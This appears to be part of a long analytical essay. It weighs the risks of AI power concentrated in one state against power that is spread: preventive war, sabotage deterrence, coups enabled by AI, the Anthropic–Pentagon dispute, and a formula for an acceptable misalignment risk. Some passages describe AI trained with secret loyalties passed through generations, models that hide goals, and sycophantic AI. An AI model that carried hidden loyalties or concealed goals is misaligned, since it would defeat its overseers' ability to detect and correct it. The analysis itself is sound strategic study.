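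In the Trust world, the result depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can each stop for good at any time, and note that the model may also fit states. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of disaster. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends, because once the risk outweighs the profit from going further, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. They will also do so if each thinks the other is probably the type that never stops.

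This fits what Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused, and that Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. It also qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safer. A team that knows how capable a rival is knows how much safety it must give up to win, but it can also stop if it knows the rival has stopped.

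### Why a rival might attack first

The states in these models can race or pause but, unlike real states, they can't attack each other. There is a well-developed theory of why real states might attack.

War is puzzling if leaders are rational. Fighting is destructive, so some division of whatever the two sides are fighting over would leave both better off than war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two reasons why states may fail to agree on one. They may hide their strength and therefore disagree about who would win, or one side may be unable to bind itself to keep the bargain, which political scientists call a *commitment problem*. Commitment problems can lead to preventive war, because a rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court or police force can hold it to the promise.

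Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader in AI and its rival share benefits worth 1 a year, such as trade and political influence. The rival can fight now for a lasting share of 0.5 but loses 0.1 a year by fighting, which leaves it 0.4 a year. It values each year's benefits at 0.9 times the same benefits a year earlier, so the total value of fighting is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 4.

If the rival waits, the leader will have a decisive strategic advantage next year and can take all the benefits from then on. The leader could offer the rival all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1. It could also promise half of every later year's benefits, but both sides know the leader could break this promise without penalty. The most it can credibly concede is therefore 1, which is too little to stop the rival from attacking.

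War leaves both sides worse off than an equal split kept forever. The split would be worth 5 to each, while war is worth only 4 to each if the leader bears the same costs as the rival. As Fearon stresses, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. The rival can therefore choose war without being aggressive or expecting an invasion.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the leader can secure 4 by fighting this year. By waiting a year it can secure 10, which is worth 9 today, so the shift is 5. The total benefits are worth 10 and war would leave the two sides with 8, so peace saves only 2. If the same shift took place over several decades, the change in any one year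 might be too small to cause a war. Fast AI progress therefore raises *t* even if it ends in the same balance of power.

Other changes to the numbers keep the peace:

- If war costs the rival more than 0.4 a year, fighting is worth less than 1 and the rival does better to accept the leader's offer. Nuclear retaliation could easily cost that much.
- If the attack only destroys data centres that the leader can rebuild in two years, it is worth 0.4 + 0.36, or 0.76, which the leader can also outbid.
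- If the rival doubts that the leader will ever gain the advantage, and would otherwise keep its half, waiting is better than war as long as it puts the chance of losing everything below 22%.

So *t* should be lower if the rival fears nuclear retaliation, if AI projects recover quickly from damage, or if the rival is sceptical about superintelligence.

A second kind of commitment problem arises when the side that strikes first has an advantage. Suppose either side has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks and a 30% chance if the other does, and that war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each side would need at least 56% of the total (0.7 × 0.8) to prefer peace, and they can't both get that much. If war destroyed two-fifths instead, each would need only 42%, and peace would be possible. AI-run cyberattacks that blind an enemy's forces could create such an advantage. Fearon doubts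 that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself, but he thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle.

States can also disagree about who is stronger. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff put the odds of defeating Russia at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised, but revealing how it planned to win would have made victory less likely. A government that had secretly built a powerful AI would be in the same position.

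There is some historical evidence that preventive motives lead to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia couldn't credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this motive alone caused the war. The best nuclear-age precedent is evidence against preventive motives leading to war, since the Soviet Union didn't attack during the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

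### How the theory applies to the United States and China

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give a fuller assessment in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that by racing, the United States could lose to China, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or help create an AI that nobody controls.

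The second and third of those risks should be counted in *t* and *m*. Losing the race is not a catastrophe as defined here, but it changes whose misuse and whose AI everyone has to worry about. Anyone who supports concentration with a particular holder in mind has to allow for the possibility that a different one wins.

Rendall and colleagues describe several routes to war besides a deliberate preventive attack. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state might let machines control its nuclear launches so that it could still retaliate. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could believe it was ahead. A country's leaders might decide to fight without knowing that cyberattacks had already crippled their forces. War could also start over Taiwan, which China claims and which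 produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to think a preventive attack is unlikely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see clear evidence of it. An attack might not stop the project. The countries at the forefront both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might run a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. The danger would then be concentrated in the short period after that state became convinced and before it was too late to act.

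Fearon himself is sceptical that AI could produce such a large shift in power. In a 2025 chapter for the RAND Corporation, *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, he argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani similarly doubt that an attacker could find every submarine at once. If they are right, a rival that falls behind in AI keeps most of its bargaining power, and the commitment problem largely disappears. But the leader would not become the sole holder either, because a rival that can still destroy its cities can resist. Anyone who uses Fearon's argument to justify a low *t* therefore can't also assume that the race will produce a sole holder.

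Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a disarming strike can cause a war even if such a strike is impossible, because a government that isn't sure its missiles would survive may use them too soon in a crisis.

### Deterring a race by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that fear of attack could deter states from trying to control superintelligence alone. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state would expect this, so none would try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already roughly describes the situation of the great powers.

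Sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres if those failed. To limit the conflict, states would explain in advance what would provoke each response and build large data centres away from cities. The proposal is meant to prevent a sole holder, so a government that wants to become one would have to overcome the sabotage.

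Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage has to succeed before the other side's project does. The rival has to find the project, recognise which training run matters and do enough damage to it. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its work or move it underground, which would make its rivals more suspicious.

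The threat may also have to be carried out more than once. If each round of sabotage had a 2% chance of starting a ruinous war (an invented figure), ten rounds would have a combined chance of about 18%. But if the threat alone stopped states from racing, it would lower both *t* and *m*.

Nobody knows which of these is more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that estimates of the chance of preventive conflict vary widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group of RAND researchers at the low end.

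### Whether the leader could promise restraint

The leader could also try to solve the commitment problem by convincing its rival that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy the rival. In the worked example, the rival would no longer prefer war if it kept its half this year and expected at least 0.39 a year afterwards. The leader could still end up well ahead if the rival believed this assurance.

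Patell and Guest examine how the United States might become believable, and find two main obstacles. The first is that a country's present behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act with far more power. The second is that a country's intentions can change, either because it gets new leaders or because its current leaders realise what they could get away with.

Many ordinary signals therefore fail. Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions doesn't work, because an aggressive state would spend just as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A public promise is better, since breaking it damages a state's reputation. But a state that can dominate the world may not care about its reputation abroad, and its own voters may not punish it for breaking a promise to an enemy.

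A penalty has to be enormous to deter the leader from taking everything. In the example, once the leader has its advantage, taking everything is worth 10 to it and sharing equally is worth 5, so the penalty must exceed 5, which is five years' worth of everything the two states share. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest see several problems with this, including that losing the chips might matter little to a country that AI had made immensely rich, and that the United States might be able to take the chips back by force.

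Other measures would remove the ability to attack. Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or that switch off when they enter another country's territory. This would work only if such weapons made up enough of the arsenal and nobody could fool their sensors. Developers could also train AI to refuse any order to destroy another state, which would give it good values in that one respect. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would have to verify that no secret data centre held a model that would obey such an order. An AI whose refusal nobody could ever remove would also be harder to correct if its training had gone wrong, so this way of lowering *t* could raise *m*.

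Patell and Guest conclude that the leader's restraint is hard to prove if the rival is sure that the leader will gain the advantage and wants to use it, but easier to prove if the rival has doubts. Modest measures, such as more congressional control over first strikes, might then reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent a war, and might need to last only until the rival caught up. Such measures help to keep the peace during the race, but if the rival catches up, there is no longer a sole holder.

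Multiplying three guesses gives a rough estimate of *t*: the chance that a rival recognises the threat in time, the chance that it then attacks, and the chance that the attack grows into a ruinous war. Guesses of 50%, 10% and 30% give 1.5%. If clear evidence of a coming advantage raised the chance of attack to 50%, the result would be 7.5%. Restraint lowers the chance of attack. Secrecy might lower the chance that the rival recognises the threat in time, but a rival that discovered a secret project would probably be more likely to attack. The estimate leaves out accidental war and the last step, in which the leader tries to disarm a rival that has waited too long. If a few of the rival's submarines survive, the war may be as bad as the one the rival decided not to start.

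### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people think the danger of misalignment is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

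Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives this some support, since the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. But the leader in their model can use its lead only for safety, because it will win anyway and gains nothing by winning faster. A real leader that wants a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to use its lead to become even stronger. A government that is 12 months ahead and spends six of them on alignment has only six left to overpower its rivals. Qian found that people in Washington had no clear answer to how far ahead would be enough, so a leader has no obvious point at which it could say it had months to spare.

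Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed without intolerable harm. It also requires an American government that cares about alignment, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, trying to build a lead could shrink it. Rendall and colleagues say China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, which would make an American sprint a worse choice than it looks.

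If a developer is using its lead to work on safety, the lead should shrink. Suppose a developer 12 months ahead delays its next system by four months to work on alignment. A competitor that continues at the same speed will then be eight months behind. If the gap stays at 12 months, the developer may be doing useful safety research, but it isn't giving up any of its lead to do so. A shrinking gap doesn't prove that the developer is delaying for safety, because a shortage of chips would have the same effect. Outsiders would need to know when the developer could have moved to its next system, when it did so, and why it waited.

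A delayed public release can give a false impression of restraint. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, a company can withhold a model from customers while using it to build the next one, and its lead keeps growing. To count as restraint, the delay has to cover training and internal use as well. Safety spending can also mislead, since companies want obedient products anyway. Patell and Guest argue, in discussing signals to rivals, that research a developer would have paid for in any case is weak evidence of restraint. The relevant figure is the computing power that the developer moved from making AI more capable to making it safer, beyond what it would have used for safety for commercial reasons.

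The best evidence would be a developer publishing a test's pass mark beforehand, failing the test, and halting until it fixed the problem. Inspectors with access to the records of large training runs could confirm the halt, and if the rival trusted them, it would quickly learn of the halt too. If a leader won't say in advance which results would make it stop, or how many months it would give up, its lead is no reason to lower the estimate of *m*.

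## Estimating what a sole holder would do with the power

Suppose the race ends without a ruinous war and the winner's AI does what the winner wants. The remaining risk is *h*, the chance that the holder misuses its power. This chance depends on who gives the orders and how people behave when nobody can stop them.

The holder may change after the race is over. Even if an elected government held the power at first, as supporters of concentration often picture, whoever captured that government would inherit its power over the rest of the world, and the AI could make the government easier to capture.

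### How a few people could capture the holder

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups were rare in mature democracies, because a plotter needs soldiers, and soldiers in a democracy are loyal to its institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

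One is AI openly loyal to a leader. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so requiring robot soldiers to obey him sounds reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys such robots in a hurry because a rival is arming. Its engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. If he later orders them to surround parliament, they may obey, especially if his AI advisers have written a convincing legal justification.

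The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might order the company's research AIs to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and a later one might run the army's drones. Military inspectors, whose own AI may be weaker than the company's, would then have to find a loyalty inserted years earlier. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, although Forethought considers today's deceptions basic and easy to discover.

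The third route is exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. A few officials with such access could hack the army's robots, many of which might share the same flaws because one company's AI designed them. A company could build its own force in secret, with no human workers to report it. Neither would need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

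Armies without soldiers matter so much because rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, quotes the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. He adds that AI may also end rulers' dependence on taxpayers, if data centres produce the state's revenue.

There is some evidence of how well this check works. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* draws on research into dictatorships and weakening democracies since the Cold War. It reports that attempts to stop a slide into autocracy succeed about 7.5% of the time when they rely on courts, legislatures and elections alone, and around 53% of the time when they also involve broad civil resistance, such as strikes and boycotts. Part of the difference may be because people resist more readily when a government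 already looks weak. But resistance works largely by persuading businesses, officials and security forces to stop complying, and a ruler who doesn't need them loses little when they stop.

Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to command enough military AI for a coup, that several companies should supply it, and that outside auditors should look for secret loyalties. It also advises governments not to put all AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A government that wants to be the sole holder may want such a project. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but thinks the safeguards would still stop opportunists, who might seize power only if it were easy.

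### How likely it is that a few people take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend, so it leaves out the danger that the AI disobeys them.

nonplus expects a president, prime minister or dictator to be involved in more than half of these cases. In one of the two likeliest routes, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI. In the other, an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for about 8 percentage points. They face the obstacle of their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra, who is less sure that a government would manage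 this, suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

nonplus describes the ranges as wide and the method as gut estimates combined with a simple model, which itself runs on more gut estimates. And the 23% measures only whether power ends up in a few hands. It gives no information about what those people would do.

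It also covers futures without a sole holder, whereas *h* concerns only futures with one. If half of the futures that nonplus considers had a sole holder, and a few people could take control only in that half, the chance of that happening there would be 46%. The half is an invented figure, but the adjustment is clearly upward, because a sole holder has already overpowered every rival country, which is one of the hardest steps towards controlling the future.

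### What a supplier can refuse

If soldiers can no longer refuse an order, the companies that make the AI might still be able to. In 2026 the American company Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its model Claude, which was already running on classified military systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

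President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the government's record justifying these actions "slim". The government could have bought another product instead, and the law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon passed over ordinary procurement channels and invoked a rarely used statute.

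At a hearing described in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that the state may decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs but may not punish the maker. In August, a judge in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by making a public example of the company, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case because the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny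 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing, noting in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The refusal had some effect. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but the company survived, and Adevărul reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November.

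But a company has much less control over what it has already delivered, as the military's use of Claude against Iran during the dispute showed. The state can also respond to a refusal by buying from a competitor. And judges may be reluctant to interfere during a war. In April, an appeals court declined to suspend the designation. In the decision, quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the military's access to vital AI in an active conflict and sided with the military.

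Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. Conditions favored the supplier, Anthropic, which had other customers, had newer models to withhold, and could sue in courts that the government broadly obeys. A sole holder that owned the most advanced AI, and used it to develop the next version, would not depend on a supplier. On the other hand, a company that can veto an elected government's use of its army has a great deal of power that no voter gave it, and it might use its next veto to serve its own interests.

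### Whether secure power improves people

Once nobody else can refuse, the outcome depends on what the people in charge want. Herd is unusually hopeful about this in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. Apart from the 1–10% risk of a very bad outcome, he expects good to very good results if one person holds superintelligence securely. He thinks people blame power itself for what the struggle over it causes, since a king who could be overthrown and tortured to death has good reason to be suspicious and cruel.

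Herd then tries to show that past rulers did most of their harm from need or ignorance. Russian nobles, he writes, treated their serfs worst when they faced financial ruin, and Leopold II of Belgium wanted the Congo's rubber. As an example of ignorance, he cites a Soviet party chief in Ryazan who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that the region had too few left for later years. Herd argues that an AI that could produce anything would remove the need, and an honest AI adviser would remove the ignorance. Making everyone rich would then cost the ruler almost nothing, so even a little goodwill would be enough for the ruler to do it.

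Herd also expects the ruler to improve over decades or centuries by hearing criticism, asking the AI whether the critics were right, and gradually revising his views. Few people would bind themselves to a fixed plan, because they would lose the freedom to change their minds. Herd jokes that humanity might have to celebrate a weekly "Samday" in the ruler's honor for a millennium, but he thinks most people would rather be remembered as heroes than villains if both were equally easy.

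The historical part of this argument is thin, because Herd says that everything he knows about late serfdom comes from asking AI models. One commenter objected that finding a motive other than sadism doesn't show that a ruler was good, since ordinary wickedness consists of hurting others for a small profit or pleasure. Herd answers that profit would no longer matter. That answer works for goods such as rubber and grain, but a ruler might also want to be admired more than anyone else, or to be loved by one particular person. AI cannot increase the supply of either, and other people might not give them freely.

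#### Who gets to the top

Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are truly malevolent, but accepts that they are overrepresented among the powerful. If 1% of people are malevolent and each is five times as likely as anyone else to end up as sole holder, the chance of a malevolent holder is about 5%. The chance rises to 10% if they are eleven times as likely, and to 17% if they are twenty times as likely. Herd's range therefore allows for fairly strong selection for malevolence, but not for the strongest one could reasonably fear.

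The selection might be weaker than in the past if taking over the world with AI depended more on technical foresight than on scheming. But if nonplus is right that most of the danger involves heads of government, whoever takes over will usually have risen through politics, and in an autocracy often by ruthless means.

#### Comfort and flattery

Other readers of Herd's debate with cousin_it doubted that safety makes people better. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with perfect entertainment might never do so. One reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no difficulty unless he asks for it.

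Herd's argument is strongest over long periods, since a ruler with centuries to live has many chances to start reflecting seriously. But he has just as many chances to do something that prevents it, such as telling the AI to remove his doubts. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of starting to reflect and a 1% chance of closing his mind, and that whichever happens first is permanent. He then has a two-thirds chance of eventually reflecting, or one-third if the two figures are swapped. More time makes it more likely that one of the two will happen, but doesn't change the odds of which happens first.

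Flattery is one way a ruler's mind can close. *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some Chinese officials are withholding bad news from Xi Jinping and others are inventing good news to please him. Herd would reply that officials lie because they are afraid, and an AI need not be. He accepts that today's models flatter their users, but expects an AI capable of superhuman strategy to be good at telling truth from falsehood. On this view, a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked.

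cousin_it thinks rulers will ask. They have always wanted yes-men, he argues, and the American government's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions suggests that they want the same from AI. China's Great Leap Forward supports him. In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong about the campaign's failures. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and the famine killed tens of millions of people. Mao had received an honest warning and punished the man who gave it. In a footnote, Herd himself grants that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead rulers to tell their AI to be sycophantic.

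#### What corrects a ruler

cousin_it also points out that the same Leopold II who ruled the Congo so brutally was good to the Belgians. The obvious difference is that the Belgians had power over him and the Congolese did not. The Congo's history after that is just as relevant. Missionaries, journalists and a British consul publicised the atrocities, foreign governments applied pressure, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took the colony away from him. A sole holder has no foreign governments to fear and perhaps no parliament.

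Famines are another test of whether better information would be enough. cousin_it notes that India's repeated famines under British rule stopped with independence. The economist Amartya Sen found no major famine in any functioning democracy with a relatively free press. He explained that a free press tells the government that people are starving, and voters punish a government that does nothing. An honest AI could provide the same information as the press, but a ruler whose hold on power is secure could still do nothing.

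This weakens the case for the low end of Herd's 1–10% range, though it doesn't prove that a typical person with absolute power would behave terribly. Secure power removes the fear, but it also removes several of the outside forces that used to limit the damage done by bad rulers.

#### How many people should share power

If a sole holder's moral views are badly mistaken, he may have nobody around him who both disagrees and has any influence. Sharing power with even a few dozen independent people with different ideologies would give him critics he couldn't simply ignore.

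One model assumes that most people, given a share of the universe, would be content with nearby resources and have little interest in the rest. It also assumes that a few people are dedicated to doing as much good as possible with all of it, and that a few others are equally dedicated to something incompatible with that. If each dedicated type makes up 1 in 10,000 people and the two types divide the distant resources in proportion to their numbers, the expected share of those resources used to do much good depends on how many people hold power. With 25 people, it is only about 0.25%, because the group will probably contain neither type. With 10,000 people it is 43%, and with a million it is nearly 50%.

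Having more powerholders also makes bargains possible. If each person values a dollar spent on some common good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on himself, no individual will pay for it. But if more than a thousand people each agree to contribute a dollar, everyone gains. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. If one person in a million were willing and able to do so, a group of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of including such a person, and a group of a million would have a 63% chance. With guesses like these, the best number of powerholders in the model is between about 10,000 and a million.

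The model treats the powerful as a random sample of humanity, but 25 people who seized power together would probably resemble one another. It also measures how close the future comes to the best possible one. Wasting distant galaxies would fall short of that future without being a catastrophe, so most of this argument doesn't raise *h*. The part about critics does raise it, because a ruler is more likely to notice a terrible mistake if others can contradict him or her. That benefit could shrink even in a world of many powers if AI becomes so persuasive that honest debate breaks down.

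### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

There has never been a sole holder in the full sense, but from 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. It used them almost at once, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. It never used them again, even though the Soviet Union was tightening its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

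Some people wanted the United States to do more with its advantage. In 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the Western powers form an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons and press the Soviet Union to join it, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet government to give way, but thought that if it didn't, a war fought before it had the bomb would be less terrible than one fought afterwards. In a 1959 television interview, he accepted that such a threat makes sense only if one is prepared to carry it out.

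Russell's reasoning closely resembles the modern case for a sole holder. He disliked the option, feared the alternative more, and believed the opportunity would soon pass. The war he feared has not happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. That is a reason not to treat a dangerous rivalry as certain to end in disaster, though it doesn't show he was wrong about the odds, because the world may have been lucky.

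The American government tried a milder approach. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The authority could inspect any country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. At the end of the year, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

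In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, which few would have predicted from the history of empires. But it asked the Soviet Union to accept inspection while the United States kept its own weapons, and it tested two more bombs in the Pacific within weeks of making the offer. Its stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949. A sceptic could say that the United States risked little by making the offer because it was unlikely to be accepted.

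American restraint is seriously limited as evidence about what a sole holder would do, because the nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and would not, by itself, make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army, for its part, could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. Nobody knows what the United States would have done if it could have disarmed its rival in an afternoon with few losses of its own.

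The holder also still depended on people. President Truman faced elections and a public that was tired of war. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947 because the soldiers wanted to go home, which robots would not. The episode is reasonable evidence that an elected government with limits on its power can hold a terrible weapon without conquering the world. It is much weaker evidence about what a government would do if AI had freed it from those limits.

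### War under a single superpower

The years after the Soviet collapse in 1991 provide a second, longer test. The United States had no rival of comparable strength, which political scientists call unipolarity. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that this favours peace. When one state is far ahead, no other state can hope to replace it as leader, so war over leadership, the most destructive kind, has no purpose. States are also less likely to misjudge who would win a war, and such misjudgment is one of the causes of war that Fearon identifies.

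Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that unipolarity prevents only wars between great powers. A weak state that opposes the superpower has no other great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons. The superpower then has a strong reason to attack before the weak state gets them. By Monteiro's count, the United States fought wars in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq during 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War.

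| Number of great powers | Share of years each spent at war | New wars per great power per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several (before 1946) | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two (Cold War) | 16% | 3.4% |
| One (after the Cold War) | 59% | 18.2% |

These figures count against Wohlforth less than they seem to, because they are averages per great power, and earlier periods had more great powers. If five great powers each had an independent 4.2% chance of entering a new war every year, at least one would do so in about 19% of years, roughly the same as under the single superpower. By this measure, the Cold War was the calmest period, at about 7%. The last row is also based on only four wars, two of which followed the same terrorist attacks.

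The size of the wars matters even more for *h*. The two world wars, fought among several great powers, killed roughly 80 million people, while the four American wars in Monteiro's count directly killed fewer than a million by most estimates. Monteiro is right that a dominant state fights often, but Wohlforth is also right that it avoids the wars most likely to ruin civilisation, which matters more for the risk of catastrophe.

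The analogy fails because a true sole holder could force its will on any state, whereas the United States could never do so with Russia or China, or even stop North Korea from building a bomb. Small states would then have no hope of acquiring a deterrent in time, which might remove the reason for many of Monteiro's wars. But the holder would also have less reason to avoid war, because it could fight with robots and lose no soldiers. About 4,500 American soldiers died in Iraq, and their deaths helped turn voters against the war.

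Both historical cases also show that a democracy's voters give foreigners little protection. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If the United States became the sole holder and remained perfectly democratic, the other 96% would still have no vote on how it used its power and would have to rely on the conscience of American voters.

### Putting a figure on *h*

These pieces allow a rough estimate of *h* from three probabilities: that a small group ends up controlling the holder, that such a group then causes a catastrophe, and that a holder which stays accountable to its citizens causes one.

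This estimate uses 40% for the first, which is close to the adjusted version of nonplus's estimate, and 10% for the second, the top of Herd's range. The third is a guess of 1%, because the United States didn't try to conquer the world with its monopoly, though that monopoly was weaker than a sole holder's power would be. Then *h* is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1%, or 4.6%. With Herd's lowest figure of 1% for the small group, *h* is 1%. If the selection of ruthless people and the lack of correction raised the small group's figure to 30%, *h* would be 12.6%.

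The definition of catastrophe changes the answer far more. Herd counts only very bad outcomes and would call a kind emperor's permanent rule a success. By Stead and Hobbs's test, that rule is already an irreversible tyranny, because a small group has disempowered most people and nobody can undo it. Taking lasting control is then itself the catastrophe, and *h* is about 41% however well the group treats its subjects. Someone who accepts all of Herd's claims about psychology could still reject his conclusion for this reason.

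On either view, the chance of capture by a small group is the most useful probability to reduce, because doing so doesn't require knowing who would be in charge or how centuries of power would change them. Divided command over military AI, independent suppliers and outside audits could reduce it, but they have to exist before the holder gains its advantage. Afterwards, only the holder could introduce them, and they would last only as long as it wished.

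## Working out how well aligned the AI must be

Rough values for *s*, *t* and *h* are enough to calculate the highest *m* at which concentration is still safer than spread. Concentration avoids catastrophe only if it escapes conflict, misuse and misalignment alike, and the probability of that is (1 − *t*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *m*). Spread avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*. Concentration is therefore safer only if

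(1 − *t*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *m*) > 1 − *s*

Solving this for *m* gives the bar for alignment:

*m* < 1 − (1 − *s*) / ((1 − *t*)(1 − *h*))

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 50%, *t* is 20% and *h* is 15%. The chance of avoiding both war and misuse is 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68. Dividing 0.5 by 0.68 gives 0.735, so *m* can be at most about 26%. If *s* is only 30%, spread has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe and concentration has at most a 68% chance, so even a perfectly aligned AI would not make concentration the safer option.

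The table adds a few more invented cases.

| *s* | *t* | *h* | Highest permitted *m* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 15% | 26% |
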